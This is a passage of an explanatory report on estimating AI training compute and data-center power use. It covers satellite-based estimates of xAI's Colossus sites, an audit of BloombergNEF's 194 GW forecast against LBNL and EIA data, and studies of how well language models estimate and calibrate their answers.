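A developer should be able to estimate its training compute to within 30%, since it knows how many chips it used and for how long. But 30% is still a wide margin near the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer reports 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true value could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ leaves some doubt about whether the model exceeds the threshold. The guidelines require developers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute, including after release.

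The mistakes in the 20,000-chip example are well outside this margin. Leaving out utilization produces an error of 60% of the reported figure, and also using the sparse speed raises it to 80%.

One of the Commission's own example estimates may be much too high. "Model H" has a billion parameters and took 370,000 H100-hours to train. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. For the other formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, to give the same answer, the model would have had to train on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. If it trained on 36 trillion, the most on that list, its utilization was only about 16%. The assumed 50% is probably much too high, or some of the hours went to other work. Calculating the total both ways would have shown the discrepancy.

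### From satellite images to chips

Outsiders rarely know the chip count or the length of a run, so they work backward from what they can see. AI chips produce so much heat that most large sites have cooling equipment outdoors, and Epoch AI counts the units and their fans in satellite images. It estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then calculates:

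IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a total capacity of 210.5 MW. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, converts to about 212 MW.

Such close agreement isn't typical. A cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, its own was between 77% and 118% of that figure. It thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

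Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for its size. It had used a model for cooling towers, which evaporate water, but the building had air-cooled condensers. Standard Amazon data centers have no obvious fans outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

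The next step is to convert power into chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a formula for the peak power of a cluster:

power = chip TDP × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE

The 1.82 comes from Nvidia's specifications for a server with eight H100s. It is the server's rated 10.2 kW divided by the 5.6 kW for its chips. For 100,000 H100s and a PUE of 1.14, the formula gives:

700 W × 100,000 × 1.82 × 1.14 = 145 MW

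Dividing a site's rated power by the other factors in the formula gives the number of chips. This estimates the site's capacity, because the formula uses rated power throughout. Using the site's average power draw instead would give too few chips.

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a stock market filing, provides a check on the 1.82 multiplier. SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, and the filing lists about 100,000 H100s with 130 MW of "compute power" at xAI's first Colossus site. The formula gives 127 MW before cooling. For 110,000 of the newer GB200s, the filing lists 210 MW. At 1,200 W per chip, the formula gives 240 MW, which is 14% too high because the rest of the server uses a smaller share of the power in the newer design.

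Epoch AI uses different factors for different purposes. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, it multiplies the TDP by 1.74 to get IT power, which includes computing equipment outside the AI servers. For the power needed by all AI chips sold worldwide, it uses a factor of 2.5, which includes cooling. The equivalent for the H100 formula is 1.82 × 1.14, or 2.07. Using 2.5 instead would lower the number of chips inferred from a given amount of power by 17%.

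Operators can also limit their chips' power, as Meta did. For its 150 MW site, the H100 formula would give only about 60,000 GB200s instead of 83,000.

The formula can at least show when a company's figures are inconsistent. The French company Sesterce announced a 250 MW supercomputer with 200,000 GPUs, which leaves only 1,250 W per GPU, including its share of all other power use. Epoch AI judged the power figure more reliable and listed the project with 120,000 GPUs. A similar check helps interpret the SpaceX filing, because "GB200" can mean one GPU or a unit with two. If the 110,000 processors were two-GPU units, each GPU would have about 955 W, less than its rated power, so SpaceX was almost certainly counting single GPUs.

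### When the images contradicted xAI

On 17 January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2, xAI's second site in Memphis, was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". News sites repeated the claim, including Teslarati in *Elon Musk’s xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online*.

Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling. That wasn't enough to run the planned 550,000 GPUs at full power even in winter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW in May.

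Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* now puts the site's IT power at 239 MW in January, when some of the new cooling wasn't finished. The estimate rises to 490 MW in early April and 946 MW in mid-June. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the whole facility would have needed about 590 MW in April and 1.1 GW in June, so Epoch AI's forecast that it would reach 1 GW in May was about right. Musk had also promised 1.5 GW by April, but Epoch AI doesn't expect IT power to reach that level until early 2027.

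Epoch AI used the SpaceX filing to refine these later estimates, so they aren't fully independent of the company. A better test is an earlier estimate from SemiAnalysis. Its August 2025 article *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers, estimated their capacity at roughly 200 MW and concluded that they could support about 110,000 GB200s. SpaceX later reported 210 MW and the same number of chips. The chip count may have come partly from xAI's announced plans, but the power estimate came from counting chillers and was within 5% of SpaceX's figure.

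In its filing, SpaceX gives the two Colossus sites a combined 1.0 GW of compute power, but this total seems to include part of an expansion that the company describes as not yet fully operational. The two clusters it describes as already online at Colossus 2 account for 430 MW, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the older site at 340 MW, which makes 770 MW at most.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that satellite images could help verify future international agreements on AI. They would work best for finding large sites and checking claims about their size. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30 to 79%), so a large training run could take place at a site it doesn't include.

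### From chips to a training run

Even an exact chip count doesn't reveal how much computation went into a particular model. Three companies use Colossus 2, and satellite images don't show which chips are training a model, serving users or sitting idle. An estimate also needs the length of the run and the model FLOP utilization (MFU).

The errors combine as they do in any other product. The first figure below converts Epoch AI's range for IT power into the two-in-three range used earlier, and the others are assumptions for illustration:

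| Quantity | Uncertain by a factor of |
| --- | --- |
| IT power of the site | 1.3 |
| Chips per megawatt | 1.2 |
| Share of the chips used for the run | 1.5 |
| Length of the run | 1.5 |
| MFU | 1.15 |
| Training compute, if the errors are independent | 2.0 |

Better satellite images would hardly reduce the total uncertainty. Knowing the site's power exactly would only lower it from 2.0 to about 1.9, because most of it comes from not knowing how the company used the chips. A developer's statement that a run lasted 60 days would help more.

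### Whether rough numbers are good enough

Compute thresholds are rough filters, so it is reasonable to ask why the estimates need to be precise. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model isn't one. California's lawmakers also recognized that their threshold doesn't separate safe models from dangerous ones. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

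For the largest developers, rough numbers are enough to tell whether a training run crosses the legal threshold. The first cluster at Colossus 2 was equivalent to about 278,000 H100s. Running in 16-bit format at 40% MFU, it would pass the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in about 11 days. If that estimate were wrong by a factor of two, it would take 5 or 21 days, and a training run of several months would still be over the threshold.

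The argument is much weaker for models near a threshold. Suppose two companies each train a model with 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and one of them forgets to account for utilization. Only that company would conclude that California's law applies to it. In effect, its threshold is about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. A company that forgets to count reinforcement learning underestimates its compute, which in effect raises its threshold. A rough threshold can still treat companies equally if they all count compute the same way.

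Rough estimates are also weak evidence that a company has broken the law. If an outsider estimates 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with an uncertainty of a factor of 2, there is about a 10% chance that the true figure is above 10²⁶. With an estimate of 8 × 10²⁵, the chance is about 37%. Either estimate could justify asking the developer for its records, which the Commission can do under the AI Act, but would not be enough to justify a fine.

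## How to audit an estimate, step by step

An outsider can find most of the errors described so far with a calculator and the original source. For a typical published figure, this procedure takes less than an hour:

1. Restate the claim in one sentence with its unit, boundary and date. Include whether it is a central estimate, an upper bound or a scenario.
2. Find the original source and compare its wording with the version you read.
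3. Rebuild the figure as a chain of factors, working out any that the source leaves unstated.
4. Mark each factor as measured, rated, assumed or requested. "Requested" covers anything that developers have only announced or applied for.
5. Replace ceilings with central values and give each one a range.
6. Reach the figure by a second route that uses different data.
7. Change one factor at a time to find the one that moves the answer most.
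8. Write down what evidence would change your verdict.

The wording comes first because the rest is wasted effort if the unit is wrong.

A July 2026 forecast by BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research firm, is a good test. According to news reports of the forecast, US data centers will need 194 GW by 2035, or about 20% of the country's electricity.

### What the 194 GW measures

The obvious reading is that data centers will draw 194 GW on average. The two headline numbers can test that:

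194 GW × 8,760 hours = 1,700 TWh

1,700 TWh ÷ 0.20 = 8,500 TWh

For both to be true, the United States would have to use 8,500 TWh in 2035. It used 4,195 TWh in 2025, according to Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026), so consumption would have to double in ten years. Here is what 20% means with other totals:

| Total US use in 2035 | 20% of it | Average power |
| --- | --- | --- |
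| 4,600–4,900 TWh | 920–980 TWh | 105–112 GW |
| 5,500–6,000 TWh | 1,100–1,200 TWh | 126–137 GW |
| 8,500 TWh | 1,700 TWh | 194 GW |

The top row assumes growth of 0.9% to 1.6% a year from the 2025 level, the range that REGlobal's *US energy outlook* gives for EIA's long-term projections. The middle row allows for much faster growth. The average in both rows is far below 194 GW, so that figure must be capacity or peak demand.

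The original source, BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), confirms this. It describes 194 GW of data centers "online" in 2035 and 118 GW of "installed" capacity in 2030. Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand* uses "demand" in the headline but correctly writes "power capacity" in the text. Other coverage was less accurate. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) describes "usage" rising to 194 GW, and Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* calls the figure "electricity demand". *US Data Center Power Demand Could Reach 194GW by 2035* (Oladimeji, 2026) says "up to 194GW", which presents the forecast as an upper limit.

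The 20% really is a share of energy. Oladimeji quotes Lloyd Arnold, who co-wrote the forecast, as saying that "one unit of energy out of five" would go to data centers.

BloombergNEF is partly responsible for the confusion. In April 2025, Kou and Limandibhratha, in *Power for AI*, wrote that "power demand" from US data centers would reach 78 GW by 2035. They then gave average demand separately, as 49 GW, or 8.6% of US electricity. Those figures make it possible to estimate the average behind the new forecast. An average of 49 GW is 429 TWh a year, and if that is 8.6% of the total, everything else uses about 4,560 TWh. If everything else still uses 4,560 TWh but data centers now take 20%, then:

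Total use = 4,560 TWh ÷ 0.80 = 5,700 TWh

Data centers = 5,700 TWh × 0.20 = 1,140 TWh, or 130 GW on average

An average of 130 GW is 67% of 194 GW. In the April 2025 forecast, the average was 63% of capacity for 2035 and 46% for 2024. According to Bloomberg's *What AI Bubble?* (2025), BloombergNEF expects AI to fill more of the existing capacity, so a rise to 67% fits its earlier work.

Another check is to compare the estimate with the world total. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) expects data centers worldwide to use 2,354 TWh in 2035. The United States would account for 72% of that if its data centers drew a steady 194 GW, and 48% if they used 1,140 TWh.

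The restated claim is that data centers with 194 GW of installed capacity will be online in the United States in 2035, and that they will use about 20% of the country's electricity, probably around 1,140 TWh. The boundary is still a little vague because BloombergNEF's summary doesn't specify whether capacity means the computing equipment or the whole facility. If it means the computing equipment, the facilities would need a capacity of 233 GW at a peak PUE of 1.2.

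Comparisons can mislead when it's unclear what a figure includes. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports that the grid supplied about 64.4 GW to US data centers in 2025, including cryptocurrency mines. As a steady draw, that would be 564 TWh, more than twice LBNL's estimate of 234 TWh for that year, which excludes cryptocurrency. The 64.4 GW is also almost certainly a capacity or peak figure, so treating it as a steady draw overstates the energy used.

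### How BloombergNEF gets to 194 GW

BloombergNEF starts from a list of announced projects and applies historic build rates to estimate how many will open. In outline:

Capacity in 2035 = capacity today + (announced capacity × share completed by 2035)

BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 has risen quickly, from 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW in December 2025 and 194 GW in July 2026. The latest revision raised it by 83% in seven months, to 2.5 times the April 2025 figure. The forecast for 2030 rose by 52% in the same seven months.

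BloombergNEF attributes the 88 GW rise in its 2035 forecast mainly to the list of announced projects, which grew by 101 GW after December. If the new announcements explained the whole rise, BloombergNEF would be expecting 87% of that capacity to open within a decade, which is hard to believe for projects at such an early stage. The true rate must be lower, since BloombergNEF also gives other reasons for the rise, such as shorter development times. Mark Daly, a coauthor, told Latitude Media that the historic build rates could be "too generous".

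The schedule leaves little room for delay. BloombergNEF finds that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft take 5.3 years to develop a data center, while other companies take 8.4. Those other companies account for 138 GW of the 194 GW. A project that one of them began in early 2026 would open in mid-2034, and an 18-month delay would push it past the end of 2035.

Other forecasters have raised their numbers. *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026) tests growth through 2030 that is 30% faster than Rhodium Group had previously considered. This agreement is weak confirmation if all the forecasters are reacting to the same announcements.

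These are the factors behind the 194 GW and the 20%:

| Factor | Value | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced projects | 101 GW more than in December 2025 | Requested |
| Share completed by 2035 | Historic build rates | Assumed |
| New grid connections | 10 GW a year, the highest so far | Estimated from past years |
| Gas plants at data centers | 48 GW needed, 124 GW announced | Requested |
| Average use as a share of capacity | About 67% (implied) | Assumed |
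| All other US electricity use | About 4,560 TWh (implied) | Assumed |

None of them is a direct measurement. The 194 GW is a kind of rating, since it is the power the sites could use rather than what they will use.

Figures for grid connections are also worth checking against the source. *AI数据中心电力需求激增，美国2035年或消耗全国20%用电量*, a Chinese news article by 卜, puts the record at 71 GW in one year, probably a misplaced decimal point in 7.1. At 71 GW a year, the grid could connect the entire 194 GW in under three years, yet the same article warns of a shortage. BloombergNEF's own summary gives the record as 10 GW.

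### Central values and ranges

BloombergNEF calculates that if the grid never connects more than 10 GW a year, data centers will need 48 GW of on-site gas plants by 2035 to meet the forecast. Without those plants, capacity would be 146 GW. Developers have announced 124 GW of on-site gas plants, but only 56% of that has a target date, and Latitude Media reports that only a small share is under construction. If developers build half of the 48 GW, capacity would be 170 GW, which is a reasonable central value.

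The estimate should have a wide range. BloombergNEF has just changed its forecast by a factor of 1.8, and Nathalie Limandibhratha, another coauthor, showed a gap of about 100 GW between firms' forecasts at a briefing. A factor of 1.4 either way gives a range of about 120 to 240 GW.

For the share of capacity in use, 65% is close to BloombergNEF's implied figures. The Texas data centers used less than half of what they had requested, so this could easily be too high, and a factor of 1.2 seems fair. The result is:

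170 GW × 0.65 × 8,760 hours = 970 TWh

If the two errors are independent, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5, which gives a range of 660 to 1,420 TWh. With other US consumption at 4,560 TWh, data centers would use 17 or 18% of the country's electricity, within a range of 13 to 24%. BloombergNEF's 20% is somewhat above the middle of that range.

These central values and ranges are judgments, and another reader could defend different ones. The errors may offset each other a little, because companies that can't build enough data centers have a reason to run the existing ones harder.

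BloombergNEF's figure of 194 GW already discounts announced projects by historic build rates. When an Ohio utility began requiring large customers to make financial commitments, the requests it had received fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. Cutting the 194 GW by the same proportion would count some of the cancelled projects twice.

### Reaching the figure from chip shipments

A good second route should avoid the list of announced projects. LBNL's model starts from shipments of chips and servers instead, and its reference case has data centers using 649 TWh in 2030. BloombergNEF's capacity forecast for 2030 can be converted with the 63% from its April 2025 forecast:

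118 GW × 0.63 × 8,760 hours = 650 TWh

A match this close is luck, since the 63% was for 2035 and came from an older forecast. At 50%, the answer would be 517 TWh. But the reported shares of US electricity in 2030 are also similar, at about 12% for BloombergNEF, according to 卜, and 11.8% for LBNL. Two methods with different inputs therefore roughly agree.

Rising from 649 TWh in 2030 to 1,140 TWh in 2035 requires growth of 12% a year. LBNL expects 21% a year from 2026 to 2030, so BloombergNEF's forecast assumes a considerable slowdown. LBNL's projection stops at 2030, though, so there is no comparable second way to estimate the 2035 figure.

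BloombergNEF's own chip-based scenario instead estimates how much capacity data centers could add if chip sales were the only limit on construction. The result is as much as 325 GW worldwide from 2023 to 2033, including 207 GW in the United States. BloombergNEF calls this an "upper bound". The headline of Walton (2026), *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, omits that label and presents capacity added over ten years as total demand in 2033.

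The scenario gives the United States 63 GW more by 2033 than BloombergNEF expects companies to build given limits on energy supply. This gap depends heavily on the scenario's assumption that 64% of the new capacity goes to the United States. If the share were half, the US total would fall from 207 GW to about 163 GW, and the gap would shrink to about 19 GW. But the scenario covers only AI servers, so including other kinds of computing would widen the gap.

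The government's long-term projections are much lower. In EIA's High Electricity Demand case, data center servers use 818 TWh in 2050. Servers account for about 65% of data center electricity in LBNL's reference case for 2030. Applying that share to BloombergNEF's 1,140 TWh for 2035 gives about 750 TWh for servers, nearly as much as EIA's high case projects for 15 years later.

This is weak evidence against BloombergNEF, because EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) states that its cases "are not predictions of what will happen" and that even its baseline "should not be regarded as the most likely".

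### Checking LBNL's path against national statistics

The agreement for 2030 is reassuring only if LBNL's projection is right. EIA's short-term outlook offers an earlier check, because it covers the whole country's electricity use, and data centers' use has to fit within that total.

Smith and colleagues put growth in data center electricity use at 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which would raise use from 192 TWh in 2024 to about 302 TWh this year. Growth of 21% in 2027 would add 63 TWh. Steady growth from 302 TWh to LBNL's 2028 figure of 464 TWh would add 72 TWh in 2027. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), released on 10 November, forecasts that power companies will generate 1.2% more electricity in 2027, an increase of about 53 TWh. Including generation by factories and other businesses raises the increase to 56 TWh. On these numbers, the increase in data center use would exceed the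 increase in the country's total generation.

The contradiction is weaker over two years:

| Growth | 2026 | 2027 | Both years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data centers (LBNL) | 68 TWh | 63–72 TWh | 131–140 TWh |
| All US consumption (EIA, July) | 74 TWh | 130 TWh | 204 TWh |
| All US generation (EIA, November) | 114 TWh | 56 TWh | 170 TWh |

Between July and November, EIA's growth figure for 2027 fell by more than half, while the two-year total fell by only 17%. Consumption and generation aren't quite the same, but most of the change came from EIA moving growth from 2027 into 2026. An auditor who ran this check in July would have found that EIA's figures left plenty of room for LBNL's path in 2027 but almost none in 2026.

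One sector's electricity use can grow by more than the national total because the total also includes declines in other sectors. Weather explains part of the difference here. EIA expects a milder summer in 2027, after a hot one in 2026, to reduce household use.

The commercial sector is a better comparison, because it includes data centers and leaves out households. In an earlier EIA outlook, described by Utility Dive (2026), commercial customers account for 56% of the growth in electricity sales in 2027, or roughly 45 TWh. By October, EIA expected commercial use to grow by 2.8% in 2027, up from 2.7% in that outlook, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). Even if data centers accounted for all 45 TWh, LBNL's path would need another 18 to 27 TWh.

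On-site generation could fill the gap. Electricity a data center generates for itself isn't a sale, so it doesn't appear in the commercial figure. A gas plant running at 1 GW all year produces 8.8 TWh, so two or three gigawatts of new on-site plants would be enough. That is a small part of the 124 GW developers have announced, but it's a lot to start up in one year. Latitude Media counted only one completed data center with no grid connection, Colossus 2 in Memphis, though some connected sites also have gas plants.

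On-site generation is less help with the 56 TWh figure, which is supposed to include it. Total generation grows by only about 3 TWh more than power companies' generation in 2027, so EIA doesn't seem to expect a surge in electricity that businesses make for themselves. But EIA may be missing some, because it bases its generation forecasts on the existing power plants in its inventory, and a data center's turbines would be absent if nobody had reported them.

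LBNL's projection may also rise too steeply in the short run, because its model doesn't include limits on the power available to run the servers. If BloombergNEF is right that energy is holding back construction, some chips will sit in warehouses or replace older ones sooner than LBNL assumes. Data centers would then use less electricity in 2027 than LBNL projects, even if its shipment figures are accurate.

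Alternatively, EIA's forecast may be too low. EIA (2026) tested a scenario with growth 50% higher in the regions where companies are building many data centers. Raising the November growth forecast of 1.2% by half would give about 79 TWh of growth, which is enough for LBNL's path but leaves little for other electricity users.

The most likely explanation is a combination of mild weather, some on-site generation and servers that start up later than LBNL assumes. The comparison makes 63 to 72 TWh look high for 2027, but it doesn't refute LBNL's projection for 2030.

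EIA's figures also suggest that LBNL's share of 11.8% in 2030 may be too low. LBNL took the country's total from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and the share implies a total of about 5,500 TWh. Consumption would have to grow by almost 8% a year from EIA's July figure for 2027 to reach that. If electricity use in the rest of the economy grows more slowly than NERC expects, 649 TWh will be more than 11.8% of the total.

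### The factor that matters most

The same applies to BloombergNEF's 20%, which could be wrong because of data centers or because of everything else. This table starts from the values behind the 20% and changes one at a time:

| Change | Data center use in 2035 | Share of US electricity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None: 194 GW, 67% in use, 4,560 TWh for everything else | 1,140 TWh | 20% |
| Capacity of 106 GW (the December 2025 forecast) | 620 TWh | 12% |
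| Capacity of 146 GW (no on-site gas) | 860 TWh | 16% |
| Capacity of 257 GW (63 GW more, the gap in the chip scenario) | 1,510 TWh | 25% |
| 50% of capacity in use | 850 TWh | 16% |
| 75% of capacity in use | 1,270 TWh | 22% |
| 4,000 TWh for everything else (almost no growth) | 1,140 TWh | 22% |
| 4,850 TWh for everything else (NERC's level for 2030) | 1,140 TWh | 19% |

Capacity affects the estimate most, so the best use of another hour would be to find out how many announced projects developers finish. Better data on the other inputs would hardly change the answer.

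### What would change the verdict

The audit supports 194 GW as an estimate of capacity but rules it out as average demand. The 20% figure is plausible but a little high, mainly because it depends on gas plants that developers haven't started building.

New capacity is the earliest evidence to watch. BloombergNEF expects 100 GW of grid connections over ten years and 48 GW of on-site gas to bring the total to 194 GW by 2035, which implies that about 46 GW was online at the start of 2026. Reaching the forecast 118 GW by the end of 2030 would take more than 14 GW a year. If data centers add less than 10 GW a year in 2026 and 2027, including sites with their own power, the 2030 forecast will almost certainly be too high, and 194 GW by 2035 will be much harder to reach. If they add 15 GW or more in both years, that would be a good reason to raise the central value from 170 GW to BloombergNEF's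 194 GW.

EIA's sales data for 2027 will test LBNL's projection. If commercial sales grow by less than 45 TWh and on-site generation turns out to be small, data centers are growing more slowly than LBNL projects, and the estimates that closely match for 2030 will look too high.

The share of capacity in use is easier to determine. BloombergNEF could publish the average demand behind its new forecast, as it did in April 2025, and a reader who needs the number can ask the company for it.

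An audit of this kind can't resolve all of the uncertainty. Limandibhratha said in July that public opposition wasn't yet a major factor, with 20 data centers canceled so far in 2026. But the week before, New York had put a moratorium of up to a year on new data centers, and 15 state legislatures have considered temporary bans. The four largest cloud companies could spend $700 billion this year, and it's unclear whether AI will earn enough to sustain that. Past build rates are also a poor guide to current projects, because companies that have never built a data center are behind 52 of the 100 largest, with a combined capacity of 87 GW.

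## Estimation practice for AI governance

An audit catches errors only after someone has published them, but governments, utilities and AI companies could prevent many of them by changing how they make and use estimates. Koomey advises regulators to analyze striking figures independently before repeating them. No agency has time to do that for every figure, so agencies first have to work out which ones need it.

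### How accurate an estimate needs to be

An estimate is accurate enough if every plausible value would lead to the same decision. An analyst can check this by finding the value at which the decision would change and seeing whether that value is plausible.

The estimates for 100,000 chips ran from 0.40 to 1.28 TWh a year, or an average of 46 to 146 MW. All of them would put the cluster far above the 1 MW threshold for EIA's proposed survey, so a threefold error would not change whether the cluster meets it.

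A much smaller error matters when a utility decides how much to build. The California utility PG&E found that its data centers' peaks averaged only about 67% of their stated load, according to *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the energy consultancy E3. Many planners assume at least 90%, which is higher by a factor of 1.3. For the 13 GW of requests that remain at the utility AEP Ohio, a planner would expect 11.7 GW of load at 90% and 8.7 GW at 67%. The 3 GW difference is the capacity of several large power plants. An error of a factor of 1.3 can also change whether a model close to a legal compute threshold is counted as above it.

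### Ranges that are too narrow

This check works only if the true value usually falls inside the range, and experts often make their ranges too narrow. For example, LBNL's 2024 range for the utilization of inference servers didn't include the value that its next report used. A range also needs a probability, such as an 80% chance that the outcome will fall inside it, so that others can later check how often such ranges were right.

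People now ask language models for many quick estimates, and researchers have tested the models' ranges too. For Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, models answered Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Ranges that should have contained the true answer 99% of the time contained it only 65% of the time on average. Asking for more confidence didn't help, as the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini show:

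| Confidence requested | Ranges that contained the answer |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 63% |
| 95% | 59% |
| 99% | 64% |

If errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, a 90% range that contains the true value only 63% of the time needs to be about 1.8 times as wide on that scale. For example, an estimate of 100 MW with a range of 67 to 150 MW would need a range of about 47 to 210 MW.

Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges with a method called conformal prediction. They gave each model questions with known answers and measured how far each answer fell outside the model's range. They found the distance that would have covered 99% of those answers and widened every new range by that distance at each end. The corrected ranges contained the true answer about 99% of the time. The method assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, which is doubtful for a forecast of AI's electricity use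 in 2035.

### Using language models as estimators

Getting the same answer from a model many times is weak evidence that the answer is right. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* analyzes 2.5 million answers from 15 models. A single answer was within about a factor of three of the truth on only 12 to 34% of questions, depending on the model. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, because a model tends to repeat its mistake on a given question. If the errors had scattered evenly around the truth, averaging would have reduced them by 74 to 79%.

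Discussion didn't solve the problem either. When copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own, their disagreement fell by 93%, but they made almost the same error on each question as before. A user who saw only the final answers would have trusted them more for no good reason.

Models are more useful when an analyst combines their estimates with data. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate 178 statistics on pay, company finance and health that they were unlikely to have memorized. The models' estimates were about as accurate as an average of five real records chosen at random, and their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. But combining estimates from OpenAI's o4-mini with five real records gave a better result than the records alone about 70% of the time.

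These tests used small or older models that had to answer from memory. Current models are much more capable and can look up a chip's specifications, so they probably make far better estimates. They can still be overconfident, at least about their own abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its ability to resolve 100 mathematical conjectures, though it was fairly good at ranking which were most promising. An agency that uses a model should ask it for each factor in an estimate and the factor's source, so that someone can check them.

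### Keeping score

Forecasters can find out whether their ranges are too narrow by keeping old forecasts and scoring them. Epstein and colleagues used a score that rewards narrow ranges but penalizes misses:

score = width of the range + (2 ÷ α) × distance of the outcome from the range

Here α is the stated chance that the outcome will fall outside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance outside the range adds 10 points. Lower scores are better. Suppose that one forecaster gives an 80% range of 600 to 700 TWh for US data centers in 2030. Another gives 521 to 843 TWh, the same as LBNL's stress test, which has no stated probability:

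| Actual use in 2030 | Score for 600–700 TWh | Score for 521–843 TWh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 649 TWh | 100 | 322 |
| 750 TWh | 600 | 322 |
| 900 TWh | 2,100 | 892 |

One result is weak evidence of whether a forecaster is overconfident, because an 80% range should miss one time in five. Five or more misses in ten would be good evidence, since a well-calibrated forecaster would miss that often only about 3% of the time. But the 3% figure assumes that the forecasts are independent. Ten forecasts of AI's electricity use could all miss because of one surprise in chip sales.

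Some forecasters already check their own work. BloombergNEF acknowledged in July that it had underestimated the data center capacity installed in 2025, according to Utility Dive. Revisions are also worth recording, because the latest figure alone doesn't show how much a forecast has changed. S&P Global reports that in June 2025 its 451 Research unit expected US data centers to need 117 GW from the grid in 2030, and that in April 2026 it raised the forecast by 56%, to 183 GW.

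Utilities have a particular reason to publish their forecasting records, because high forecasts can benefit them. In most of the United States, they earn guaranteed profits on what they spend on power plants and grid expansion. St. John writes that over the past decade, many utilities routinely overestimated growth.

Tracking individual projects would also help. In October 2026, the US Department of Energy urged federal regulators to track whether each project opens or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled", as Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*. The department wanted this information so regulators could charge the right customers for new power plants. The same records would show what share of announced projects developers complete, which is the most important unknown in BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035.

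### What data centers and developers have to disclose

Governments are starting to require some of the missing data. These are some of the main rules and proposals:

| Rule | Who reports, and what | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EIA survey | US data centers of 1 MW or more: energy use and site characteristics | Proposed, starting in 2027 |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | US utilities: electricity sold to data centers | Approved by Congress in December 2026 |
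| Federal register of large loads | US utilities: customers that use 50 MW or more | Approved by federal regulators |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Customers that request 75 MW or more: similar requests elsewhere in Texas | Passed in 2025 |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment: energy use | Adopted in 2023 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models: known or estimated energy use, for regulators on request | Applied since August 2025 |

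EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren in April that it planned a mandatory survey, but its November notice doesn't specify whether companies must respond. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. Voltgrid News reports the notice's estimates of about 8.7 hours and about $830 per response. That is very little compared with the tens of millions of dollars a company spends on even a 1 MW site.

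The utility reports would come from a bill to speed up energy permits, which Edwards (2026) describes in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. Patel (2026) reports in *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* that Congress has sent it to the president. The bill would add computing sites to a form that utilities already file with the EIA, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), which also describes the register of large loads.

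These rules still leave gaps. Utilities' sales figures would miss electricity that data centers generate for themselves, though EIA's survey could cover it, since its pilot studies asked about on-site generation. Texas doesn't require a developer to disclose a duplicate request in another state. None of the rules in the table requires an AI developer to publish how many chips it used for a training run or how long the run took, the two facts an outsider most needs to estimate the run's compute.

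### A rough number now or a careful one later

New data will also arrive late. EIA's survey would collect figures for the previous year, so the first results would describe 2026. At the 25% annual growth that LBNL expects, a perfect figure that is two years old would understate current use by a factor of about 1.6. A rough estimate of current use that is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 could be just as good. Adjusting the old measurement for estimated growth since then is better than using either alone.

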